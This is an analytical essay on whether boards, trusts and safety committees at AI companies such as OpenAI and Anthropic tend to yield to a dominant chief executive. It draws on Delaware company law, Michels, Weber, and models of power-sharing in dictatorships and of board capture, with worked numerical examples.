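# Concentration of executive power in collegial oversight bodies of AI companies

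## Collegial bodies, chief executives and the powers they share

Some companies that develop advanced AI place part of their control in collegial bodies, whose members hold authority jointly and decide by vote or consensus. Boards of directors are the familiar kind, and a few AI companies have added trusts and safety committees. The chief executive runs the company from day to day, and the board should supervise them. The question is whether such bodies tend, over the years, to yield to a dominant executive, meaning one person whose wishes the body no longer refuses in practice, whatever its written powers. This change from shared authority to a dominant executive is called "the shift" below. Governments, companies and other organisations have long shared authority, and their record bears on how often the shift happens and whether anyone can foresee or resist it. At an AI company, the stakes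 include who can stop the release of a dangerous model.

### How a Delaware company divides power

The vocabulary comes from company law, mostly that of Delaware, where Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and many other large American companies are incorporated. The law text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional structure as a triangle with shareholders at the base. Shareholders choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and the other officers, set policy and oversee the officers' work. Shareholders also vote on a few fundamental changes, such as amendments to the charter (the company's founding document), but only the board has the right to run the business. According to Open Casebook, a corporate law textbook, every American state has an equivalent rule.

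Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* provides that a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to hand daily management to a chief executive and keep only the supervision.

Each director has one vote unless the charter gives some directors more. By default, a majority of all directors must be present for a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of them can carry a decision. The bylaws, a company's internal rules, may lower the quorum to as little as a third, which would let three of the seven meet and two decide. The rules may also require a supermajority, meaning a threshold above one half, such as two thirds.

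Holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. Two exceptions matter for AI companies. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a particular director, only that class votes on removing that director without cause.

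OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only where doing so also serves the shareholders financially, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Section 365 of the Delaware Code instead requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these directors need not maximise value for the shareholders when control of the company changes hands, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported.

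The public benefit corporation form widens what directors may consider, but it does not change who picks them, who can dismiss the chief executive or what information the board receives. It may even help a forceful executive, who can defend an unprofitable plan by pointing to the mission and a profitable one by pointing to the shareholders. The form is also not hard to leave, since Delaware law stopped requiring a supermajority of shareholders for conversion into or out of it in 2020.

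According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), Nasdaq's rules define a "controlled company" as one in which one person, or a group acting together, holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees for nominations and executive pay, or yearly evaluations of those committees.

SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, qualifies as a controlled company because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has voting control. Anthropic qualifies because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic uses the exemption for controlled companies to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Investors can infer from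 the label that someone controls the board, but not whether the same person runs the company.

### Five powers to ask about

When a collegial body and a chief executive share power, control depends on who chooses the body's members, who can dismiss the executive, who receives information, who sets the agenda, and who can veto a decision. These are often different people.

The power to choose members works slowly but probably reaches furthest, since whoever fills the seats now decides whose judgement the executive will face in five years. Shareholders formally hold this power, but they mostly vote on candidates somebody else has nominated, which is why stock exchanges care who sits on a nominating committee. If a trust chooses members, somebody still has to choose the trustees. Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University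 of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that boards normally decide whether to remove the chief executive, and that a controlling shareholder who wants a different result relies on the power to replace the board (Wang and Binnie, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, 2026). Directors can therefore act against the controller, if only until they are replaced. At SpaceX, however, only holders of class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He held around 94% of that class shortly before the company's stock-market listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.

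Access to information is a less visible power and easier to lose. Outside directors usually have other jobs, and they learn about the business largely from the executives they supervise. The section of the Delaware Code that puts the board in charge also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The protection is reasonable, since few people would serve without it, but it also means that a director who honestly trusts the chief executive's account and never checks it faces little legal risk. A body with its own staff, or a right to question employees directly, depends less on that account than one that waits for the quarterly presentation.

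Another power is control of the agenda, which determines which matters come before the body, when, and with which options already excluded. Section 141 has detailed rules on quorums and votes but none on who sets the agenda. In practice, the chair tends to set it. Musk chairs the SpaceX board himself, and Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is chief executive. A body can also lose this power because no document says that a given question belongs to it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

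OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto. It can require safety measures or halt a model's release, although the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. How useful a veto is depends on the powers over information and agenda. A committee cannot stop a release it hears about the morning after, and will find it very hard to stop one it hears about the evening before, with customers waiting. Each use of a veto also loses its holder some goodwill and perhaps makes reappointment less likely, while the executive does not face these losses for making proposals.

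### Authority on paper and authority in fact

Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules, while real authority is the actual ability to decide. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes the legal right to intervene from actually intervening. OpenAI's board encountered this difference in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and he returned four days later.

Power can shift when someone changes the rules. A charter amendment can remove a board's right of dismissal, or a restructuring can place a new body above an old one. A company can also change the law that governs it by moving its legal home, as Tesla did when Musk took it from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court voided his $56bn pay package (Delaware's supreme court later reinstated it). Texas law lets a listed company bar shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock from suing on its behalf, and SpaceX, also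 a Texas company, has adopted the full 3% threshold. Changes like these are documented, so anyone can compare the old rules with the new ones.

Power can also shift without any change in the rules. This happens when directors stop asking for second opinions, the chair stops putting contested items to a vote, or a committee stops making recommendations it has learned will be ignored. Courts are unlikely to step in, because Delaware defers to the business judgement of directors who act loyally and carefully, as the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. Outsiders may never learn of these shifts. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the quality of a company's governance is hard to judge because the law requires companies to disclose so little.

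Even full minutes might not show whether a board constrains its chief executive. A board that approves everything may be facing a dominant executive, or one who quietly drops any plan the board would refuse. In the second case the board has considerable authority, but the minutes look the same. An observer can tell the two cases apart only when the executive strongly wants something the board opposes, and such clashes are rare and mostly private.

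Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, complicate the split between rules and habits because they can concentrate power without a change in either. Facebook, now Meta, gave such shares to several early holders, including Mark Zuckerberg, before it listed in 2012. Wang and Binnie note that voting power became concentrated later, as early investors reduced their stakes. SpaceX's share structure has a similar effect. A class B share generally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its holder sells it, so the remaining class B holders gain relative voting power with each sale.

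### Where a shared body can end up

Four outcomes are possible.

1. Power stays shared. Members disagree, votes go different ways on different questions, and no single person's support is necessary for a decision.
2. One member leads among equals. This person usually sets the agenda and speaks for the group, but can lose a vote on something important and can lose the position.
3. One person dominates. The body still meets and votes, and it no longer refuses.
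4. Outsiders decide. Investors, a government, a large customer or the staff have the last word, whatever the body and the executive would prefer.

A chief executive who leads a board is hard to tell apart from one who dominates it, since both look like a strong executive with a supportive board. A workable test is whether the board has refused the chief executive something he or she cared about, and whether the refusal held. The result can vary by subject, since the same board may be firm on executive pay and passive on safety, or the reverse.

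People arguing about boards and executives tend to forget the fourth outcome. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares the legal structures of leading AI companies and argues that, whatever their form, they resolve tensions in favour of financial interest because training and running AI systems requires so much outside capital. If she is right, much of the dispute over who chairs which body matters little. But a board that shares power can yield to investors as readily as a dominant executive can, so her claim about what the companies do does not settle who inside them holds the power that investors leave over.

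### Who holds final control in late 2026

Outsiders can check who formally controls these companies. A restructuring in October 2025 left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI's commercial company, and it remained in control on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At Anthropic, which listed in November, the Trust has a majority of board seats, but the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes through an entity called the Founder LLC, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A majority of the seven directs that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so no single founder controls it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the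 Trust. Musk held more than 82% of SpaceX's votes in early December, while SpaceX and Tesla were still negotiating a merger, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX*.

| Company | Who holds final control | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director of the commercial company | Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, unless founders and employees join to overrule it | Anthropic; thezvi |
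| Google DeepMind | Its parent Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company with super-voting shares for Google's founders | Lévesque; Mint |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, through super-voting shares | Wang and Binnie |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through his votes in its owner, SpaceX | SpaceX; Yeni Şafak |

At Meta and at xAI's owner, the chief executive also holds the votes that choose the board, so he already shares little authority with it. Alphabet differs because the founders who hold its super-voting shares no longer run the company. A shift of power to the chief executive is possible mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he still answers, at least formally, to a body he does not control alone.

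## The view that shared power ends with one person

Some people expect shared control at OpenAI and Anthropic to be temporary. They think any body that shares power with a capable full-time leader will eventually stop refusing him, however carefully lawyers wrote the rules. They attribute this partly to ambition, but mostly they argue that each concession looks sensible to the members who make it, because a large organisation needs things only a settled leader can supply.

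Two sociologists developed the basic argument in the early twentieth century, and political scientists and economists later turned parts of it into formal models, though none of them was writing about AI companies.

### How members lose control to a few leaders

Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties* (1911), found that a few people ruled even the socialist parties and trade unions of his day. These organizations were a hard test for his thesis because they existed to oppose rule by the few.

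He starts with the single worker, who can do nothing against an employer. A thousand workers can do something, but only if they organise. A thousand people cannot easily conduct business in one hall, and ten thousand cannot even hear the speaker, so the workers have to appoint delegates.

At first the members control their delegates closely. Among the Italian farm workers whom Michels describes, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected and could not open wage talks until every member had signed a written authority. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each of them could learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Many early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

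These arrangements broke down because the work got harder. Negotiators came to need knowledge of law and accounts and skill in public speaking, and drawing lots does not reliably select people who have all three, so the parties began to train officials. Berlin had a party school from 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 got a post as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. Michels thought such schools unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members.

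Once the leaders are experts, the members can no longer judge what the leaders do. The members read summary reports, and the important decisions move to committees that meet in private. This happens without any change to the rules, which still describe the leader as an employee under instruction. Michels calls the members' control by this stage "purely fictitious".

The leader then becomes hard to remove. Only he knows the business, so dismissing him would embarrass the party and leave it without a substitute. After some years he regards the post as his own property. Michels thought being indispensable was a leader's main source of power, and that leaders used it by offering to resign. In 1864 Ferdinand Lassalle, president of the General Association of German Workers, faced a proposal to change its rules. He told the members he would leave unless they protected him from such friction, and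 they expelled the critic. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian Chamber resigned their seats after a dispute with party members over the general strike, and the voters returned 21 of them.

Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He conceded that wider education could make members better at checking their leaders, but he thought that laws limiting leaders' dominance would weaken before the leaders did.

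Unlike a party of thousands, a board of seven can meet in one room, and its members are often experienced executives, so Michels's points about crowds and their incompetence do not apply to it. They fit a large company's many shareholders better. Two of his other points do apply to boards: part-time members depend on a full-time expert, and they fear losing someone who seems irreplaceable.

Michels also puts an executive committee of about six people, rather than one person, at the top of his pyramid. Its members quarrel with one another and with younger rivals. By his standard, a company run by a united board is already an oligarchy.

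His evidence is also somewhat suspect. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against their leaders' wishes, he said the miners had mistakenly assumed the leaders approved after hearing them threaten a strike for months. When leaders give way to members, he usually says they are only pretending to submit. Some of these readings may be right. But if he can always explain away members' defiance and leaders' concessions like this, it is hard to see what an organisation could do that would count against his view.

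### How a few leaders become one

Max Weber discusses small governing bodies in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of the first part of his *Economy and Society*. He calls shared authority "collegiality", a term that covers both bodies that must vote before they act and groups of officials who can each block the others, such as the consuls of Rome.

Weber expected purely advisory bodies to last. In a body that has to govern, he expected the leading member to become pre-eminent in practice and sometimes in the rules too. His examples include bishops, popes and prime ministers. In the British cabinet as he described it, a prime minister had to consult ministers who were formally his equals, and their resignations could bring him down. He thought large states had since weakened this kind of equality in favour of the prime minister.

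His reasons are mostly practical. Decisions take longer when several people must hear the case and agree. Policy becomes inconsistent because the majority that settled a question in March may not exist in June. When something goes wrong, nobody can say whose fault it was, because the members share responsibility, and in a large body each member has almost none. Members therefore have good reasons to let the leading member act between meetings, and after that member has acted well several times, they hardly need to ask for permission.

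Weber saw pressure from outside the collegial body too. He thought the people under it were more likely to demand a leader than to defend it. He also observed that large business interests preferred to deal with a single political chief, who was easier to influence in private. An investor with billions in an AI company might well prefer to deal with its chief executive for the same reason.

AI companies only partly fit Weber's conditions. They need speed to match a rival's release or secure a data centre before someone else does, but they need care to judge whether a model is safe. Weber says that shared bodies weigh decisions more thoroughly and that people still turn to them where thoroughness matters more than speed. By his argument, a board could lose control of commercial strategy but keep its say over safety. A company that treats every release date as an emergency removes that protection,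 because safety decisions must then be made quickly too.

According to Weber, purely advisory bodies survive under almost any ruler. Their survival does little to limit the ruler's power, since a ruler can usually ignore advice. But some advisory bodies have gained real power. The Roman Senate formally only advised the magistrates, yet its resolutions came to bind them, chiefly because it controlled finance and because senators and magistrates belonged to the same class.

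Weber also describes a long shift of power from one person to a group. European monarchs lost power to boards of trained officials because the monarchs understood too little of finance and administration to resist experts who acted together. Emperor Maximilian, for example, had to create financial bodies, which fought his habit of pledging securities on a whim. A prime minister eventually took charge of the ministers and officials, but only after a long period in which the group had more power than the ruler. In an AI company, the chief executive usually knows more than the board, so on Weber's account the chief executive has the advantage, though it would be smaller if the board had its own experts.

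### Why colleagues do not act in time

Michels and Weber explain why members come to rely on a leader. They say less about why members who dislike the result do not stop it while they still can. Weber notes that a chief is stronger than any one member of his staff but weaker than all of them together, so whether the staff can stop him depends largely on whether they act together.

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models this problem for dictatorships. A dictator governs with a coalition of allies whose support he needs. He wants to use his position to take power from them, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat is less effective because the allies see only unclear signs of what he is doing. A reshuffle in the security ministry, for example, might be routine or the start of a power grab. A coup can also fail, with terrible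 consequences for the people who tried it.

The allies therefore tolerate small, ambiguous steps by the leader to gain power. Each successful step strengthens him and makes a later coup less likely to work. Svolik calls the dictatorship "contested" while the threat of a coup still restrains the leader, and "established" once he has so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

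A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than Svolik's model, shows how a minister's doubt about the leader's intentions helps the leader. Suppose the minister's influence is worth 10 to him. It will fall to 6 if the leader is grabbing power and nobody stops him. A successful coup keeps it at 10, and a failed one reduces it to 0. If the minister is certain that the leader is grabbing power, a coup is worth the risk when its chance of success is above 60%, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader is doing so, waiting is worth 8 on average, and the coup's chance of success must be above 80%.

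Suppose the real chance that a coup succeeds is 70%. The minister would act if he were certain, but he only has a suspicion, so he waits. By the time he is certain, the leader has put his own people in the ministry and the chance has fallen to 50%. A coup is now worth 5 to the minister, less than the 6 his remaining influence is worth. He no longer has reason to attempt one, even though waiting was reasonable each time.

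The leader has a reason for restraint under the same arithmetic. If he cut the minister's influence from 6 to 2, even a coup with a 50% chance of success would look attractive again, so a careful leader leaves his colleagues enough influence that a coup isn't worth the risk. In a review of research on power-sharing in dictatorships, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) say a central idea of recent work is that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle.

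In Svolik's model, a dictatorship may or may not end with one secure ruler, and he uses this difference to explain why dictators' time in office varies so much. If allies could see every step the leader took and could easily remove him, their threat to do so would work, and he would have little reason to test it.

Company directors are much better placed to remove a leader than a dictator's allies are, because they need only a majority vote, and a court will normally uphold a valid one. Boix and Svolik (2009) stress that no independent authority guarantees a power-sharing agreement in a dictatorship. According to Svolik's figures, cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

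Directors do face a milder version of the same problem. A director who challenges the chief executive and loses will probably not stay on the board for long. The early signs are also ambiguous in a company, because a late report or a missing agenda item usually has an innocent explanation, and a director who objects to one looks petty.

### Why a board might agree to it

Directors may also willingly give up some of their independence for good reasons. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously chosen boards of directors and their monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a chief executive can help choose the board and still, in many cases, be effectively supervised by it. In their model, a board supervises well if it is independent, and its independence depends on open or tacit bargaining between the sitting directors and the chief executive over who will fill vacancies.

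Hermalin and Weisbach argue that the chief executive's power in this bargaining comes from how able he seems compared with possible successors. In their working-paper version, the directors update their estimate of his ability as results come in. Success therefore gives him more influence over who joins the board, and the new directors are likely to watch him less closely.

Suppose a company's directors think it would be worth $100bn under the present chief executive and $90bn under the best replacement they could find. He wants a friend appointed to an empty board seat and might leave if they refuse. Directors who care only about shareholders could reasonably agree if they expect the weaker supervision to cost less than $10bn. After a bad year they might value the company at only $92bn under him, and he could then demand very little. A chief executive who does well for several years can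 get several friends appointed.

This is much the same as the indispensability Michels described, except that the chief executive has to keep earning it. When results are poor, the directors regain bargaining power and can choose more independent colleagues. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) surveys research suggesting that company performance, a change of chief executive and a change of ownership all affect how boards evolve.

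The model alone therefore does not produce a one-way movement towards a dominant executive. That also requires allies who joined when the executive's reputation was strong to keep their seats after it declines. They may then continue to vote and help to choose the next director.

A chief executive might also prefer to use his leverage to raise his pay rather than to weaken the board. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a model in which chief executives dislike independent boards and also bargain over pay, and found that most of the surplus from the bargaining went to pay. The founder of an AI company may care more about control than money, and so might bargain differently.

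### Two vacancies in four years

In a hypothetical five-member body that includes its leader, removing him takes three votes, and he will not vote against himself. Every two years one of the other original members leaves, and the leader gives the seat to an ally who always supports him.

The table also assumes that, after a serious failure, each other member would vote for removal with 70% probability, independently of the rest.

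| Year | Leader and allies | Other members | Votes needed | Chance of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

At the start, the other members can remove the leader even if one disagrees. From year two, they must be unanimous. In year four, only two remain and removal is impossible, although the rules have not changed. The chance of removal has already fallen by almost half at year two, when most members are still people the leader did not choose.

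Researchers define "co-option" as the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. In the example, co-option is only 40% when removal becomes impossible, so an observer who waited for it to pass 50% would notice too late. If removal took four votes instead, the first vacancy would be enough to make the leader safe, so a supermajority rule that the founders adopted for stability would have halved the time he needed.

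The dates depend on simplifying assumptions. If departures fell at random among the four members other than the leader, the member who left in year four would be his ally a quarter of the time. The leader would then become safe from removal after about four years and eight months on average. Allies can also change their minds. If each had a 10% chance of voting against him after the failure, the chance of removal in year four would be about 10%.

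### What the leader has to control

The five-member example depends entirely on how vacancies are filled. Suppose instead that the remaining members fill each one by majority vote. When the first member leaves, the leader needs the votes of two of the other three to seat an ally. If they keep refusing, he is no safer after ten years than he was at the start.

If they agree even once, perhaps because he has had a good year, the leader's position becomes much stronger. After the next departure, he and his ally face two other members. One ally is then enough to block any candidate the pair dislikes, because a tied vote leaves the seat empty. The other two members also don't have enough votes to remove him.

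An outside body with the power to appoint can break such a tie. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are bodies of this kind, so neither company's chief executive has the formal power of the leader in the example. Either executive might reach the same result by influencing the people who make the appointments, but that would probably be slower and less certain.

Control of information affects when members act. In the example, members who foresaw every step would still be outvoted if they waited until year four, but they would know to act earlier, while they could still win a vote with one of them dissenting. In Svolik's model, clear information also discourages the leader from trying to take more power, because it makes the allies' threat credible. The bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach describe depends on information too, because directors who learn about results mainly from the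 chief executive may overrate him.

The knowledge advantage that Michels describes arises because the leader works at the organisation full time and the others do not. The leader has it even without hiding anything, so a rule requiring the chief executive to be honest would leave most of it in place.

Weber's argument depends least on the leader controlling the body. Even if a leader appoints nobody and hides nothing, business may arrive faster than the body can meet, and the members will then delegate power to him. But as long as they keep their votes and know what he is doing, they can take it back. If only this argument applied, the usual result would be a strong leader who can still be outvoted or removed.

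A leader who controls neither seats nor information may still have power through the threat to resign. Rules on appointments do not weaken this threat, because it depends on people outside the body, namely the employees who would follow the leader and the investors who backed him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. The threat works only while people believe that nobody else could do the job. A board with a credible successor ready has less reason to give in, but a chief executive has little reason to help the board find one.

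## The view that rules and rivals can keep power shared

Other scholars accept most of this account but reject its conclusion. They agree that a leader who appoints the members, controls the information and faces hesitant colleagues will probably come to dominate, but argue that many leaders lack those advantages. In their view, whether power shifts to one leader depends on conditions that can be identified in advance and that founders can sometimes create. Switzerland's Federal Council, whose seven members govern jointly, is an obvious example of power staying shared, and Chile's military junta is a more disputed one. The organisation theorist William Ocasio similarly asked whether chief executives of American companies become more secure or face more challengers the longer they stay in office.

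Even among dictatorships, rule by one unconstrained person is less common than the word "dictatorship" suggests. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite research finding that many dictatorships rest on a balance between factions, none of which can defeat the others. They also warn that models with one dictator and one subordinate are a mathematical convenience and do not describe a real government.

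### Why an ally may refuse to help

A junta is a small group, usually of military officers, that governs jointly after seizing power. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin argue that whether a junta ends in one-person rule depends on its members' relative strength. They base this on a model of coalitions they had published a year earlier.

Each member in the model has some strength, such as troops, money or loyal followers. Any group with more than half of the total strength can expel the others. Nobody can make a binding promise, so members who expel a colleague together may later turn on each other. Each member wants above all to avoid expulsion, and after that to have as large a share of power as possible.

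Two members can share power only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one expels the weaker. Three members can share it even if they are unequal. If their strengths are 4, 5 and 6 (invented numbers), the strongest may ask the middle one to help expel the weakest, since together they have 11 out of 15, which is enough. But the middle member refuses, because she would then be alone with someone stronger and would be expelled next. The weakest member has the same reason to reject any offer, so power stays shared even though the members don't trust each other.

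If the strongest member's strength grows to 8, nothing changes, because the other two still have 9 between them. At 10, he outweighs them both and can expel them. Because a gradual rise in his strength changes the outcome suddenly, colleagues who judge their safety by the previous year may get no warning.

The number of members also matters. A group of four with strengths of 4, 5, 6 and 7 is unstable because the three weaker members can expel the strongest and form the safe trio just described. If members are almost equal, groups of three or seven are stable, while groups of four, five or six shrink to three. Expelling anyone from a group of seven takes four members. Three of those four could then expel the fourth, so whoever expects to be the fourth won't join in.

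The model is useful for its definition of strength, but it cannot show how many directors a company should appoint, because a director who loses a seat does not lose everything. A chief executive has one vote on the board like everyone else, but his strength in the model's sense also includes whatever gives force to his threat to resign. If his strength exceeds the other directors' combined strength, their equal votes will not protect them.

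The model's members also know exactly how strong everyone is and see every move as it happens. Real colleagues don't.

### What regular meetings add

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that a dictator can benefit from setting up a party, legislature or advisory council that might restrain him, because it helps him share power with his allies and so helps his regime survive longer. As in Svolik's earlier model, the allies see only unclear signs of what he is doing, and he cannot easily prove that he is keeping to their bargain. A council that meets on fixed dates and keeps records helps with both problems, because everyone hears the same account and can compare it with the last one. If a meeting is cancelled, all the allies notice the warning at the same time.

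The minister from the earlier coup example shows how much this can matter. His coup had a 70% chance of success, and with the same payoffs he should act only if he is more than 75% sure that the leader is grabbing power. Suppose he starts out 20% sure, and that a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained reshuffle, appears in 90% of the years when the leader is grabbing power and 30% of the years when he is not. After one such sign the minister is 43% sure, so he waits.

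Then a council starts to meet every month, and the leader has to explain each reshuffle to his allies. Innocent reshuffles mostly stop looking suspicious, so the warning sign now appears in only 5% of the years when the leader is not grabbing power. Seeing the sign once makes the minister 82% sure that the leader is grabbing power, so he acts.

An honest leader also benefits, because his allies are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. That gives him a reason to accept a council he could have refused. Egorov and Sonin mention similar research, in which an autocrat may prefer openness because it strengthens a power-sharing agreement.

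Boix and Svolik think meetings can keep power shared only if the allies could credibly rebel. Once one person has become too strong for them to do so, the council becomes ineffective or breaks down. Many dictators have reason to fear their allies. Of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1945 and 2002, coups removed 205, according to a count by Svolik that Egorov and Sonin cite.

### When a grab for power does not pay

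A small calculation combines the two arguments. It comes from neither paper, and its numbers are invented. A leader is considering a grab that would be worth G to him. His colleagues detect it with probability d, and once they have detected it they punish him with probability r. Punishment costs him V. He gets away with the grab whenever they miss it or fail to act, so the threat deters him when

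d·r·V > (1 − d·r)·G.

Let G be 20, V be 100 and r be 0.6. If his colleagues have a 50% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 30 and the expected gain is 14, so he leaves things alone. If they have a 20% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 12 and the expected gain is 17.6, so he goes ahead. The colleagues are equally brave in both cases, and only their chance of noticing changes.

With these values of G and V, the product of d and r must exceed one-sixth. Colleagues who punish 60% of the grabs they detect must therefore detect about 28% of all grabs, and those who punish only 30% must detect about 56%. Because the two probabilities multiply, better information makes no difference if the board never acts on it.

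If the leader makes a smaller grab, taking 2 instead of 20, and still risks losing 100, the product needs to exceed only about 2%. With an even chance of noticing, the colleagues would deter him by acting on as few as one detected case in 25, which even a timid board could manage in theory. But directors hardly ever dismiss a chief executive over a late report or a missing agenda item, so r may be close to zero for steps of this size. A board could instead impose a small penalty, such as refusing the next request until the report arrives. The leader would lose much less than 100, but the directors might actually do it.

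### The conditions

Four conditions decide how large those probabilities and losses are.

1. The members are of similar strength, so that no one person outweighs the rest.
2. The leader's conduct is visible to the other members, and each knows that the others have seen it too.
3. The members can remove the leader, and he believes they would.
4. Someone outside the body enforces its rules, including the result of a vote to remove him.

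Visible conduct raises d. The other three mostly raise r, though outside enforcement also raises V, because a leader loses little from a dismissal that nobody enforces.

Similar strength is probably the hardest of them to write into rules. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state. This strengthens people who might challenge him and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. A seat on a council that controls nothing does little to restrain him. In a company, the nearest equivalent to access is a budget, a staff or a decision that a director controls without the chief executive's permission. Executives who sit on the board have budgets and staff, but the chief executive can usually take both away.

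Company directors already have outside enforcement, which a dictator's allies lack. Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator and his deputy cannot write a contract that covers betrayal, because a fallen dictator cannot punish the person who betrayed him. However, courts will not make directors use their votes, and they do not help against a chief executive who has persuaded every director to agree with him.

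### How a leader can undo the conditions

The person who would gain most from weakening these conditions is often the one best placed to do it, and can begin by choosing whom to appoint. Egorov and Sonin describe a dictator choosing a deputy who must judge whether a challenge to the regime is serious. A capable deputy can tell strong challengers from weak ones, so when he sees a strong one he can be fairly sure that he will gain by changing sides.

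Suppose half of all challenges to a dictator are weak, and a deputy who joins the losing side loses 10. A deputy who recognises 80% of weak challenges will betray the dictator for any reward above 2, while one who recognises only 20% will do so only for a reward above 8. An insecure dictator therefore has reason to prefer the less able deputy.

Some evidence suggests that leaders choose this way. Bai and Zhou (2019), whom the survey cites, found that China's Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. The political scientist Victor Shih calls Mao Zedong's late appointments a "coalition of the weak". Egorov and Sonin suggest that Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, may also have surrounded himself with incompetent loyalists, because he had seen Goldman Sachs's board oust its chief executive in 1999. This is only a conjecture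 about one man's motives and shouldn't count for much.

A leader can also partly hide his conduct. The survey includes a model of censorship that fits a board fairly well. Suppose the directors think there is a 30% chance that the chief executive is right for the job, and would dismiss him if they learned nothing else. He cannot fake the results, but he designs the reporting system, so he decides which measures reach the board and what counts as a pass.

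The reporting system that is best for him produces a good report whenever he is right for the job, and also in 43% of the cases when he is not. After a good report, the directors see a 50% chance that he is right for the job, which is just enough for them to keep him, and he keeps his job 60% of the time. Even if the directors know the reports are slanted, only he benefits from the system, because they make the right choice 70% of the time whether they follow the reports or dismiss him without one.

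This stops working if he can also rewrite bad results afterwards and does so too often, because the directors then learn almost nothing from good reports. Rewriting results works less well if the directors have other sources of information. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of East Germany in 1989, where viewers who could use Western television to spot misinformation disapproved of the censorship. For a board, the equivalent might be regular private conversations with the people who test the models.

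The best reply to the objection is that weakening the conditions is itself a grab for power. While the conditions hold, colleagues can see and punish attempts to pack the council or cut back the reports. A leader who would lose by seizing power openly would also lose by weakening the conditions, provided his colleagues treat the two as equally serious. On this reasoning, a body that starts well protected can stay that way for a long time.

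But deterrence has to hold all the time. Suppose the leader's colleagues, who detect half of all grabs and punish 60% of those they detect, become indulgent after a very good year and would punish only 30%. His expected loss is now 15 and his expected gain is 17, so he acts, perhaps by appointing two friends to the board. A year later the others may be willing to punish him again, but he is now stronger and the board is more favorable to him. If the chance of such a lapse were only 5% a year, there would be a 40% chance of at least one within ten years.

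The conditional view is closer to Michels's than it looks. He expected a steady drift towards rule by a few. On the conditional view, power can stay shared or settle on one person, but a lapse can move a body from shared power to dominance much more easily than anything can move it back. Estimating how often lapses happen, and how often members recover from them, requires empirical evidence that these models do not provide.

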